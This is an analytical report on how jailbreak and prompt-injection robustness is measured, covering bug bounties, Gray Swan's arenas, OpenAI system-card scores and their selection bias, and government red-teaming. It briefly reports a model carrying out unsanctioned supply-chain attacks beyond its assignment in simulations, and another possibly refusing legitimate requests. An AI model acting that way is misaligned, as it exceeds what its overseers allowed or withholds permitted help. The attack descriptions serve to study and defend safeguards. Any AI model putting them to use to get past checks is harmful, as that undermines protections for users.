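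Anthropic also changed the rules for the two latest versions. It raised the top prize to $35,000, replaced four of the questions, showed participants sample questions with their grading lists, and paid extra for detailed answers. Apart from the new questions, these changes should have made jailbreaks easier to find or more rewarding, which counts in the newer systems' favour. But Anthropic also stopped deducting credits for each attempt, which can lower the jailbreak rate per attempt if people use their attempts carelessly. To limit this effect, it counted attempts only from users who had more than 5% of their requests blocked.

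### What hours survived can show

Sharma and colleagues estimated that participants in the 2025 bounty spent a total of 4,720 hours on it, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Because nobody timed the participants, the researchers counted the blocks of time in which each person used the system, then calibrated the total against participants' own reports. They acknowledge that people may have overstated their hours.

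If a universal jailbreak were equally likely to turn up in any hour, the rule for zero successes would also apply here, and the 95% upper bound on the rate after $T$ hours without one would be about $3/T$ per hour. For 4,720 hours, the bound is about one every 1,600 hours. At the low end of the estimated hours, it is about one every 1,100 hours.

But hours from different people are not interchangeable. The 183 active participants spent an average of about 26 hours each, although some must have spent far longer. The only universal jailbreak found against the 2026 exchange classifier took 100 hours. A thousand people who each gave up after 26 hours would work 26,000 hours in total, but they might never find an attack that takes one person 100 hours. A report of total hours is therefore much more useful if it also states how long the most persistent participants worked.

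The total also depends on who the attackers are and what tools they use. The two-stage system largely withstood the bounty's participants, but Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that experts outside the bounty, using automated tools and a lot of effort, found universal jailbreaks for it. The hours people spend on attacks are therefore not a lower bound on the time an automated attacker would need. An automated attacker can try far more variations in an hour than a person typing, and the number grows with the computing budget. The same caution applies to the expert-hours that government testers report. Cheaper automation can also make an old figure obsolete even if the safeguard hasn't changed.

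### From a competition to a benchmark

The largest archives come from Gray Swan, an AI security company that runs public competitions. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin et al., 2025) describes one it held with the UK AI Security Institute in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models in 44 simulated jobs, such as a medical clerk with access to patients' records. They tried to make the agents break explicit rules, for instance by revealing another patient's file. More than 62,000 of about 1.8 million attempts succeeded (3.4%), and every model failed at least once in every scenario it was tested in. Prompt injections hidden in outside content worked in 27.1% of user sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly to the agent.

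Zou and colleagues then took attacks that had worked on one model and tried them on the others. Attacks that worked on the more robust models usually worked on weaker ones too, and models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses. *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk about the competition, reports that 15% to 50% of attacks transferred, depending on the model.

To build a benchmark from the archive, the researchers used a stricter AI judge to remove doubtful successes, then sampled up to five attacks for each combination of model and scenario, for a total of 4,700. They ran these attacks on 19 models, including two that had not been in the competition. One attempt was enough to break the rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios. With ten attempts, the figure was close to 100% for most models. These rates are far above 3.4% because the benchmark contains only attacks that had already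 worked on at least one model.

Sampling the same number of attacks from each combination stops the most popular targets from dominating the benchmark, but it also means the benchmark includes as many attacks on the weakest model as on the strongest.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses Gray Swan's first Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, in which 464 people attacked 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if it made the agent do something harmful without revealing this in its reply to the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

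This archive became a benchmark of 2,679 attacks, of which only 44 came from successes against Opus 4.5. Those 44 worked 44% to 81% of the time on every other model. None of the attacks taken from Qwen3 VL, a weaker model, worked on Opus. Across the whole benchmark, attacks succeeded 53% of the time against Qwen3 VL and 2.5% against Opus. Opus is clearly more robust, but its 2.5% rate is partly due to how few of the attacks were strong enough to threaten it.

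Archived attacks that succeeded in the competition also don't always work again. The judge saw each attack only once during the competition, and many failed when the researchers repeated them on the same model. A tester who runs each archived attack once on a new model therefore can't tell whether a failure comes from a better defence or from chance.

### The archive behind a figure for GPT-6 Astra

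Gray Swan has kept running the arena. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August of that year. Attacks from the first two of these rounds were later used in a safety metric for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Gray Swan selected 1,810 attacks, covering agents that write software, operate a computer or use other tools, and tested Astra on them. OpenAI reports the estimated chance that at least one attack succeeds within a given number of attempts, averaged across the scenarios. Within 15 attempts, the figure was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. (Gemini 2.5 Pro's 8.5% in the earlier arena is the share of single attempts that succeeded, so the two numbers have nothing to do with each other.)

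This is good evidence that Astra resists these attacks better, since both models faced the same archive and the gap is wide. The risk in a single scenario is harder to infer from the 8.5% average, which could come from a small risk in every scenario or near-certain failure in a few. OpenAI also gives estimates for one and ten attempts, which help to distinguish these cases, but separate results for each scenario would be better.

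The gap may be partly due to how the two models were set up. OpenAI says that the Astra version had its safeguards enabled but doesn't say whether Sol did. In the first arena, by contrast, Gray Swan had asked developers to switch off such filters.

The attackers adapted their attacks to the models they faced in the winter and spring. Astra came out in September, so against it these attacks form a static test set. They may not be fully held out either, because after the first arena Gray Swan gave each developer the attacks on its own models to help make those models more robust. New rounds help with both problems, as long as testers use the new attacks before developers do.

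The *Beam Model Technical Report* also describes a three-week Gray Swan bounty on prompt injection against the agents in real products. The bounty's results should reflect the risk to a user's agent more closely than the arena's results for models without filters do.

### How prize rules and entrants shape the numbers

Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* gives the rules of its 2025 agent competition, including how it divided $171,800. Each participant could score only once for each scenario on each model, so the number of breaks on the leaderboard is a poor guide to the number of weaknesses. Fifty people who found the same weakness would add 50 breaks, while one person who found five weaknesses in one scenario on one model would add only one.

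Gray Swan also shared $45,000 equally among breaks, so an easy one earned as much from that pool as a hard one. This gave participants good reason to attack weak models first. Microsoft's LLMail-Inject, a competition to attack an AI email assistant, instead gave teams bonus points for solving levels that few others had solved, according to *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge LLMail-Inject* (2025). A rule like this should lower the overall success rate even if the defences stay the same, because it draws attempts towards the hardest levels.

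Prize rules can also determine how serious the discovered failures are. Anthropic's 2025 bounty paid participants once an answer contained half as much detail as an unprotected model's answer, so they had little reason to look for more serious failures. Sharma and colleagues list this as a limitation, and paying extra for detail in 2026 was a sensible response.

Gray Swan set aside $10,000 for over-refusals. This money can buy useful examples, but the number of submissions isn't an over-refusal rate, because participants are searching for refusals and nobody counts the harmless requests that the agents handled properly.

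People who enter these contests have free time, expect to enjoy them or hope to win. Anthropic also screened applicants for experience and ethical judgment, which is sensible when the subject is weapons but makes participants less like the attackers Anthropic wants to stop. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes a US public exercise that let any adult resident enrol and attracted 457 people. Open enrolment brings in more varied knowledge, but an hour of testing by a beginner is weaker evidence of security than an hour by an expert.

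A few people can also dominate the results. In the first prompt injection arena, a single participant wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Without that participant, several models would have looked safer. To guard against another source of bias, the arena hid the models' names and shuffled their order for each participant, so that people couldn't concentrate their attacks on well-known models.

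OpenAI's o3 entered the 2025 agent competition late, after participants had spent weeks developing attacks on other models. Zou and colleagues warn that this may have inflated the success rate of attacks on o3. A model included from the start would have faced many of the failed early attempts, which lower the rate.

A competition's success rate and reported size depend on which submissions are counted. Dziemian and colleagues removed exact duplicates, meaning identical text sent to the same model in the same scenario, but still counted a copy with one word changed as new. Such near-copies lower the success rate if they fail and raise it if they succeed. For the LLMail-Inject contest, Microsoft reports 370,724 submissions from 621 participants, while the dataset published in *LLMail-Inject* (2025) contains 208,095 unique submissions from 839 participants. Because the numbers of participants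 also differ, the difference between the submission totals isn't a count of duplicates.

The choice of denominator can matter even more. Participants in the arena could try an attack and see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit the attack to the judge. They made 271,588 attempts, submitted 67,634 and succeeded with 8,648. The success rate is therefore 3.2% of attempts or 12.8% of submissions. Dziemian and colleagues use attempts, which is better for estimating how often an attack works but counts every unsubmitted attack as a failure.

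**How organisers word the task.** In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) rewrote the instructions from five real exercises, including the 2025 agent competition, into 45 versions that varied the type of harm and how specifically it was described. The same attacker model used each version, making 22,500 attacks in total on five target models. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples and less often when they defined the harm explicitly. Success rates were also higher for very broad or very specific descriptions of the harm than for those in between. People might respond differently from the attacker model, but organisers who change their instructions between rounds can't assume that a change in the success rate comes from the models being tested.

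## Scores tracked across successive models

Developers face a similar problem when they track safety scores over time, because they change their tests as well as their models. They publish the scores in the system cards that accompany new models. Between its cards for o1 in December 2024 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI replaced nearly every test, usually because its models had come close to the maximum score. Comparing scores from different cards can therefore be badly misleading, though comparing two models within one card can be informative.

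### From refusal sets to Production Benchmarks

The *OpenAI o1 System Card* (OpenAI, 2024) reports how often GPT-4o and o1 avoided unsafe answers to two sets of harmful requests. On the Standard Refusal Evaluation, GPT-4o scored 99% and o1 scored 100%, so the test barely separated them. On the harder Challenging Refusal Evaluation, GPT-4o scored 71.3% and o1 scored 92%.

OpenAI also measured over-refusal. GPT-4o answered only 48% of harmless requests that combined text and images, compared with 96% for o1. The share of harmful requests handled safely fell from 99% for GPT-4o to 96% for o1, which looks like a small decline relative to the improvement.

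By August 2025, OpenAI had decided that the Standard set was no longer useful for detecting small changes in safety. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) announced that the company would soon stop publishing the set's results and rely instead on Production Benchmarks, which it had introduced a month earlier with its ChatGPT agent. These benchmarks consist of conversations modelled on real use, in several languages and usually several messages long. Another model judges whether the replies break OpenAI's policies. OpenAI chose cases that its existing models handled badly, so the failure rates are much higher than in ordinary use.

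On the new set, GPT-5's fast version did significantly worse than GPT-4o in two categories, threatening hate speech and sexually exploitative content. OpenAI's researchers read the sexually exploitative replies and judged the violations minor, but minor and serious violations count the same in the score.

Some categories soon reached the maximum again. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives extremism scores of 100% for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and 92.5% for GPT-5.5. The decline may be smaller than it looks. OpenAI doesn't give the size of the set, but all its published extremism scores for these models fit a set of 53 conversations. If that is the size, GPT-5.5 failed four. If two equally safe models had four failures between them, one model would have all four about one time in eight. OpenAI found that most of the declines in GPT-5.5's results were not statistically significant.

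### Four versions of a jailbreak test

OpenAI tested o1 on four collections of jailbreaks. The first came from real ChatGPT conversations and the second from human red teamers. OpenAI made the third by applying public jailbreaks to prompts from the Standard set. The fourth was the academic benchmark StrongREJECT, on which OpenAI measured how safely a model responded to the most effective 10% of jailbreak techniques for each prompt.

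For GPT-5, OpenAI kept the name StrongREJECT but inserted the jailbreaks into its own prompts and reported the share of safe replies in each category of harm. The reasoning version of GPT-5 scored between 99.5% and 99.9%. These scores cannot be compared with o1's, which covered only the most effective tenth of jailbreak techniques, because a model's average across all techniques will normally be higher.

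OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, describes a third version. OpenAI removed the examples that all its models, including the much older GPT-4o, had consistently handled safely. Suppose one model fails on 20 of 1,000 prompts and another fails on 10, and both handle the same 900 safely. They score 98% and 99% on the full set, and 80% and 90% without those 900 prompts. The difference is now easier to see, and the second model still fails half as often as the first. But a reader who compared the first model's 98% in one system card with its 80% in the next would wrongly think it had become much less safe. The test would also miss any failures by later models on the discarded prompts.

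Before releasing GPT-5.4, OpenAI replaced StrongREJECT with conversations in which an attacker can probe the model and change tactics. The attackers' strategies came from internal red teaming. GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5 on this test, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). OpenAI was still changing the test and called the results "directional rather than definitive".

### Two retired prompt injection tests

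Connectors link a model to outside services such as email. OpenAI's Connectors test hides known prompt injections in the data that these services return. Its Search and Function-Calling test uses a similar format with stronger attacks. The GPT-5.6 card gives the share of attacks that each model resisted:

| Test | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connectors | 64.9% | 97.1% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |
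| Search and Function-Calling | 42.3% | 56.8% | 69.7% | Not reported | 91.0% |

The biggest gain on Connectors, from 64.9% to 97.1%, came with GPT-5.2. In that model's card, OpenAI says its prompt injection tests, one of which used simulated email connectors, came from the same data as the model's training, and cautions that they don't measure how well a model resists new attacks. If the Connectors test also used this data, much of the gain may show only that GPT-5.2 had learned to resist attacks like those in its training.

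OpenAI dropped both tests for Astra on the grounds that recent models had saturated them. This is clearly true of Connectors, but the Search and Function-Calling test could still separate some models when OpenAI last published its results. GPT-5.6 Sol failed against 9% of the attacks, while the cheaper GPT-5.6 Terra failed against 5.4%.

Retiring a saturated test also has a drawback. A test on which every model scores 100% cannot measure progress, but it can still show when a later model does worse. If a future model resisted only 90% of the Connectors attacks, the public would no longer learn this from the system card.

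### Why scores from different cards rarely compare

OpenAI rightly warns that scores from different cards are generally not comparable. Its forecasts of harassment show how large the error can be.

To make these forecasts, OpenAI takes real ChatGPT conversations with an existing model, has a new model rewrite the last reply, and uses software to label any violations. OpenAI estimated that 56 in every 100,000 of GPT-5.5's replies would break its harassment policy, before counting the effect of other safeguards. It later estimated 8.6 in 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI changed its method between the two cards, so the drop of more than 80% doesn't by itself show that harassment fell. When OpenAI used the new method for both models, it found no statistically significant difference in harassment.

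Even the score for one model on one named test can change between cards. GPT-5.5 scored 96.3% on Connectors in its own card and 100% in the GPT-5.6 card. This may be because OpenAI uses recent versions of older models for its comparisons, but OpenAI doesn't give a reason for this particular change.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a card for updated models released in August, shows how much scores can differ between versions. On the Production Benchmark for sexual content, GPT-5.5 Instant originally scored 83.6%, then 98.9% after an update in May and 97.0% after another in June. The August version of GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.4%, better than the original GPT-5.5 Instant but worse than the June version. OpenAI compared the new model with the June version, which users had been getting until then, and acknowledged the decline. It added that another safeguard, which the benchmark does not cover, is meant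 to keep graphic erotic content from reaching users.

Judge errors can also distort comparisons between models. GPT-5.5 scored 86.8% on hate, down from 94.3% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI found that the judge had penalised GPT-5.5 for translating hateful text at a user's request, which the company's policies allow. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI merged the hate and harassment categories, so readers can't track either category from the earlier cards to this one.

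A decline on a test may also not appear in real use. In conversations with simulated users about self-harm, the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol gave safe replies 90.1% of the time, compared with 96.7% for the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI saw no corresponding increase in undesirable replies when it tried the new model with real users, and said it would investigate the difference.

### A test built from one model's failures

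Running older models on a new test, as OpenAI does, gives every model the same prompts and the same judge. The comparison can still be unfair if the testers chose the prompts because an older model failed on them.

Suppose models A and B each fail on 200 of the same 10,000 prompts, with no failures in common. Testers then build a test from A's 200 failures. A scores 0% on it and B scores 100%, although the two models are equally robust. If B is the newer model, its developer could report a huge improvement in good faith.

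Adding B's failures makes the comparison between A and B fair again, but it creates the same problem for the next model. In this table, model C also fails on 2% of the prompts, and no prompt defeats more than one model:

| Prompts in the test | A resists | B resists | C resists |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| A's 200 failures | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| A's and B's 400 failures | 50% | 50% | 100% |
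| A's, B's and C's 600 failures | 67% | 67% | 67% |

To treat C fairly, testers also have to attack C and search as hard as they did with A and B. If they found only half of C's failures, the test would have 500 prompts, and C would score 80% while A and B would each score 60%.

Testing every model on all 10,000 prompts would also be fair, but inefficient for studying failures, because nearly all the replies would be safe.

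Chance adds to the bias. Suppose A fails half the time on 400 prompts and never fails on the rest. The first run will produce about 200 failures. If the testers run A again on those 200 prompts, it will resist about 100 of them, so its score will rise from 0% to 50% without any change to the model. Testers should therefore rerun the old model on the finished test instead of assuming it would fail every prompt.

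Real models share some weaknesses, as Gray Swan's 2025 agent competition showed, so the bias is usually smaller than in the example. If 30% of A's failures also defeated B, B would score 70% on the test instead of 100%. B would still score 70 points higher than A, even though the two models are equally robust.

Production Benchmarks carry the same risk, since OpenAI built them around cases that its existing models handled badly.

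### GPT-6 Astra's jailbreak scores

GPT-Red was one of the attacker models that wrote the prompts in Astra's static jailbreak set to defeat earlier GPT models. OpenAI reports the share of attacks that each model refused, and later added results for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two cheaper models from the same family:

| Type of request | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
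|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 11.5% | 5.8% | 97.3% | 85.8% | 73.8% |
| Biology, severe | 12.1% | 10.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% | 73.0% |
| Violence, moderate | 22.3% | 21.6% | 94.7% | 89.5% | 77.0% |
| Violence, severe | 38.0% | 48.3% | 98.3% | 90.5% | 89.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 57.0% | 59.0% | 91.5% | 79.8% | 87.5% |

In cybersecurity, the 95% confidence interval is 88.4% to 94.4% for Astra and 53.9% to 64.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so a lucky sample of prompts can't explain the gap. But these intervals don't account for selection bias. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores in biology are close to the 0% that model A got on a test made from its own failures. Those biology scores show that the attackers were good at beating earlier models, but they don't measure how often a typical jailbreak would have worked on those models.

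Comparisons among the three GPT-6 models are fairer, because the attackers targeted their predecessors. Astra did best in every category. Luna beat GPT-6 Sol in cybersecurity, but OpenAI cautions that some of Luna's higher scores may come from refusing more requests in general, including legitimate ones.

OpenAI doesn't report separate scores for the held-out attacker, which supplied half the prompts in each category, but the combined scores limit what they could be. Astra failed on 2.7% of the high-risk biology prompts. If all those failures were in the held-out half, it still refused 94.6% of that half. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% of the same prompts, so it refused at most 11.6% of the held-out half. Astra's advantage in biology therefore extends to attacks from a source it didn't see in training.

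In cybersecurity, the same calculation shows that Astra refused at least 83% of the held-out half. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% overall, so it could have refused every held-out prompt and only 18% of the others, though this is unlikely. Separate scores for the two halves would show how many held-out prompts each model refused.

Testing with a held-out attacker shows whether Astra can resist attacks from a source that was not in its training, but it doesn't remove the selection bias, because that attacker was also trying to beat earlier models.

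Astra's multi-turn test handles both problems better. The attackers adapt their strategy to the model's answers during a conversation, so each model faces attacks aimed at its own behaviour. OpenAI had kept these attackers out of training and describes them as quite different from the ones it trained on.

OpenAI reports the results as a function of the attack budget. With a budget of $n$ attempts, a model succeeds only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all $n$. A large budget makes small differences between models visible. Suppose attempts are independent, and one model resists 99% of them in every scenario while another resists 99.9%. After one attempt, their scores are less than a point apart. After 100 attempts, the first model has resisted every attempt in 37% of scenarios and the second in 90%. This test therefore takes much longer to saturate than one that counts single attempts.

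However, the judge's false alarms also add up over many attempts, so OpenAI expects the scores to vary more at high budgets.

OpenAI found that Astra did better than earlier models on this test and calls the result "promising evidence of robustness generalization". It is stronger evidence than the static scores, although the static table shows larger gaps. A remaining weakness is that the attackers' strategies came from internal red teaming, so they may work better against the older models that OpenAI's red teamers had practised on.

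### Prompt injection scores near the maximum

OpenAI now tests resistance to prompt injection mainly with attacks by GPT-Red. Astra resisted 99.79% of GPT-Red's indirect attacks, which are hidden in outside content, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The failure rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, a factor of about 18.

Both figures are averages over single attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed about 98% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 19% of the time against Astra. An attacker who learned from failure would probably do better against both.

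GPT-Red can adapt to each model, so this test doesn't have the selection bias of the static jailbreak set. But GPT-Red is not a held-out attacker, since OpenAI also used its approach to train Astra. Astra also did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on Gray Swan's archive of human attacks, which is a useful check from another source.

On direct attacks, Astra scored 99.99%. OpenAI considers this test saturated, only a month after it added GPT-Red's results to the GPT-5.6 card.

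### Which protections were switched on

OpenAI ran the Production Benchmarks and both of Astra's jailbreak tests without its production safeguards, so the scores measure only the model's own behaviour. OpenAI doesn't specify the setup for GPT-Red's prompt injection tests.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, tested Astra with safeguards on. Its BioTIER test includes requests that a system should refuse and harmless ones that it should answer. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra allowed 95.3% of the harmless requests, down from 99%.

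The 17-point gain on BioTIER is far smaller than the gain of more than 90 points, from 5.8% to 97.3%, on the high-risk biology jailbreaks. Those jailbreak prompts were designed to defeat older models, so the larger gain doesn't mean that every kind of biological safeguard has improved that much. The two tests measure different things, so the difference between their gains isn't an estimate of the selection bias.

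OpenAI's own biology tests, which cover only the model's replies, show a similar pattern. The score for safe handling of severe requests rose from 94.3% to 99.8%, while the score for avoiding over-refusal fell from 98.9% to 97.8%. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses fewer harmless requests overall, but these results suggest biology is an exception.

### Regression tests and fresh attacks

A regression test, unlike a progress score, checks whether particular repairs still work. Developers want every new model to score close to 100%, because a lower score means that an old weakness has returned. Selection bias is not a problem, since the test isn't meant to estimate how often attacks succeed in general.

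OpenAI ran its regression tests on Astra with the safeguards on and found no material regressions. To test the known cybersecurity jailbreaks, it used ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Neither the original jailbreaks nor systematic variations on them produced a successful attack.

OpenAI then searched for new techniques and found more jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop software attacks. It added protections against them and continued testing. Although Astra had passed every regression test, OpenAI still needed fresh red teaming to find its remaining weaknesses. OpenAI's testers could read the model's reasoning and the safeguards' internal policies, which outsiders can't, so an ordinary attacker might have taken much longer to find the same jailbreaks.

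Testers can also use fresh attacks to compare models if they treat each model the same way. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared three Anthropic models this way: Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1. The researchers used four families of automated attack to pursue 7,826 harmful goals, making hundreds of thousands of attempts. A panel of five AI judges reviewed every apparent success and counted it only if at least four agreed.

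All three models resisted most of the attacks. Fixed methods of disguising a request almost never worked, and most of the successful attacks adapted over repeated attempts. Tracking only fixed disguises would have given all three models nearly perfect scores and missed most of the remaining risk.

Using the same panel for all three models avoids the changes of judge that make OpenAI's cards hard to compare, but the judges may still be more accurate on some models than on others. The panel also reviewed only apparent successes, so it could remove false alarms but not recover successes that the first round of judging had missed.

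## Government testing and the effort needed to break safeguards

When nearly every attack on a model fails, testers can learn more from the effort the first success took than from the success rate. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures this effort by timing its experts while they look for a universal jailbreak. Its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also attacks AI products before and after release, but its published results on AI agents are success rates.

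### Access by agreement

Both institutes test OpenAI's models under voluntary agreements. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model and depends on developers' goodwill. A developer can therefore decide whether AISI gets access and which version it sees.

The right version of a model to test depends on the question. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), from the AI Security Institute (AISI), describes tests of whether the two models could break into a simulated company network. AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards for these tests and warns that the results do not reflect how the public versions perform. A stress test of the safeguards needs them switched on, and it goes faster if the testers can also switch them off one at a time.

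OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) describes the access UK AISI had when it stress-tested OpenAI's biological safeguards. AISI received prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the models with some protections removed, and OpenAI's internal policy on biological misuse. It could also read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations, and OpenAI turned off some mitigations and its system for banning accounts. Outside attackers have none of these advantages, so an expert probably achieves more in an hour of such testing than an equally skilled outsider would.

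The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) doesn't name the models in its safeguard comparisons, because the institute wants to show trends rather than rank developers. It also withholds details of high-risk tests to prevent misuse.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) does name models elsewhere, even when the results are unflattering. Its *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra, with its cyber classifiers turned off, made attacks outside its assignment more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 did. AISI ran these simulations before Astra's release and published the results about three weeks after it. Dependence on goodwill hasn't stopped AISI from criticising a developer, although outsiders can't tell what it has chosen not to publish.

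### New attacks on an old benchmark

In January 2025, CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. Agent hijacking is its term for prompt injection that makes an AI agent act against its user. The researchers tested an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo, a simulated workplace that Nasr and colleagues later used in their study of adaptive attacks.

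The strongest attack already available in the benchmark succeeded 11% of the time. The US researchers then worked with red teamers from AISI to develop new attacks, the strongest of which succeeded 81% of the time. The 11% figure measured the agent's resistance only to attacks that were not designed for it, so the increase does not mean the agent had become weaker.

The researchers also repeated attacks, since an attacker can usually send more than one email. The average success rate rose from 57% for a single attempt to 80% after 25. This comparison has a different baseline from the first, so the two increases can't be combined. If each attempt had a 57% chance of success in every scenario, 25 attempts would have succeeded virtually every time. The rate reached only 80% because attacks almost never worked in some scenarios.

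Third, the study improved the metric by adding scenarios with more serious consequences. These tested whether an attacker could make the agent run malicious code, send out large amounts of data or carry out automated phishing. They matter because an average over all scenarios gives a harmless unwanted email the same weight as the theft of a database.

### Repairs to ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5

In July 2025, CAISI applied the same kind of attack to a real product, ChatGPT Agent, which can browse websites and operate a computer on a user's behalf. CAISI had early access, which helped it understand the design, and later attacked the released version.

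OpenAI reports that CAISI found two new security flaws. Under certain circumstances, they could have let a sophisticated attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach during a session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI at first thought the product's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. It then got past those protections by combining the flaws with agent hijacking, and the full chain of attacks worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

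Testing with a set of prompt injections would have missed the software flaws, and a conventional security review might have dismissed them as harmless. The success rate of about 50% shows that the chain was practical, but it applies only to one combination of flaws that OpenAI has since removed.

AISI's work on biological misuse lasted longer. From May 2025, it searched for universal jailbreaks against the safeguards in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI attacked again, with meetings about once a week. The work produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product's code, fix how it enforced its policies, or train its classifiers further.

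One group of flaws lay in the product's configuration, which let malicious content enter or leave without triggering moderation. AISI found these flaws by testing the whole product. A test of the classifier alone would have missed them because the content never reached the classifier.

The findings also changed later tests. OpenAI collected universal jailbreaks that AISI had found against its monitors, and used them to improve the monitors and measure the improvement. This collection works as a regression test. OpenAI also used AISI's results to build custom test configurations that help testers study a suspected weakness directly.

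OpenAI reports that AISI concluded the full moderation system was substantially stronger by the end. Finding a universal jailbreak by then took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags, so a real attacker would probably have lost the account before finishing. OpenAI doesn't report how many flags there were or how many hours AISI spent, so readers can't tell how much stronger the system became.

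### Starting and stopping the clock

Expert time to a universal jailbreak is the working time that skilled testers need to find one. The measurement ends when somebody succeeds, whereas bounty organisers often report the total hours that many people spent without success.

Deciding when to start counting the hours is harder. Suppose a team spends 20 hours writing an attack program, then uses it to break four systems in one hour each. The team could report one hour per system, or six if it divides the preparation equally among them. It could also count all the preparation toward the first system and report 21 hours for that one and one hour for each of the others. The team could honestly report any of these figures, but readers would judge the first system very differently depending on which it chose.

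Teams and tools also complicate measurements of expert time. If two experts work together for three hours, the total is three hours if the tester counts elapsed time and six if the tester counts labour. A program that runs overnight may add nothing to the experts' time. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. As with bounty hours, a tool like this can make an earlier measurement of expert time obsolete.

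The effort needed to break safeguards can also be measured in money. FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives the cost of finding a universal jailbreak by random search for each model and type of harm. Where the search found none, it gives a statistical lower bound on the cost. One way to calculate such a bound is the rule for zero successes. If each dollar spent has the same small chance of producing a jailbreak, spending $3,000 without finding one supports, with 95% confidence, an average cost of at least $1,000. The figure depends on the search method, and a cleverer attacker might pay far less.

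The time measured to break a safeguard depends on what counts as success. The universal jailbreaks in AISI's *Trends Report* reliably extract prohibited information, and the answers are nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI first assesses how much forbidden behaviour a jailbreak unlocks, then how much of the model's ability remains. The second step matters because some jailbreaks make a model less capable. A tester who stopped timing at the first forbidden answer would report a much shorter time for the same system.

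OpenAI reports that four private red-teaming organisations found no jailbreak in Astra that met the company's criteria, even though it had told them which layer of the safeguards blocked each attempt. It doesn't say how many hours they spent, so readers can't tell a long, serious search from a short one.

The measured effort also depends on the testers' skill. Clymer and colleagues propose that red teamers should have at least the resources and access that a developer expects novice attackers to have. If the testers are more capable than novices, the time they take is a cautious estimate of what a novice would need, but not of what a well-funded group with its own specialists would need.

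### Ten minutes and seven hours

The AI Security Institute (AISI) reports two stress tests of biological safeguards, on models released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to break the first model's safeguards and more than seven hours to break the second's, about 40 times as long. Once jailbroken, the first model complied with 98% of the harmful requests and the second with 89%. AISI notes that compliance doesn't show whether the answers were accurate or whether a novice could use them.

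The two times measure different work. On the first model, the expert found and applied a publicly known vulnerability, so the ten minutes exclude the time someone else spent discovering it. On the second, the expert had to invent a new and complex attack. If the expert had published that attack and the developer had not fixed it, the next person might also have needed only minutes.

A large ratio can also arise by chance when each model is timed only once. If two systems were equally hard to break and success were equally likely in every minute, one search would still take at least 42 times as long as the other about 5% of the time. AISI also chose this pair as an illustration from a larger body of tests, which makes an extreme ratio more likely. The need for a new attack is better evidence of a real improvement than the exact ratio.

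Progress was also uneven. AISI gives three further comparisons of the expert time needed for a strong universal jailbreak:

| What differed | Easier case | Harder case |
|---|---|---|
| The provider, with biological requests in both cases | 30 minutes | More than ten times as long |
| The type of request, on the same model | 10 minutes (not biological) | 5 hours (biological) |
| Access to the model's weights | 20 minutes (anyone can download them) | 5 hours (the developer keeps them) |

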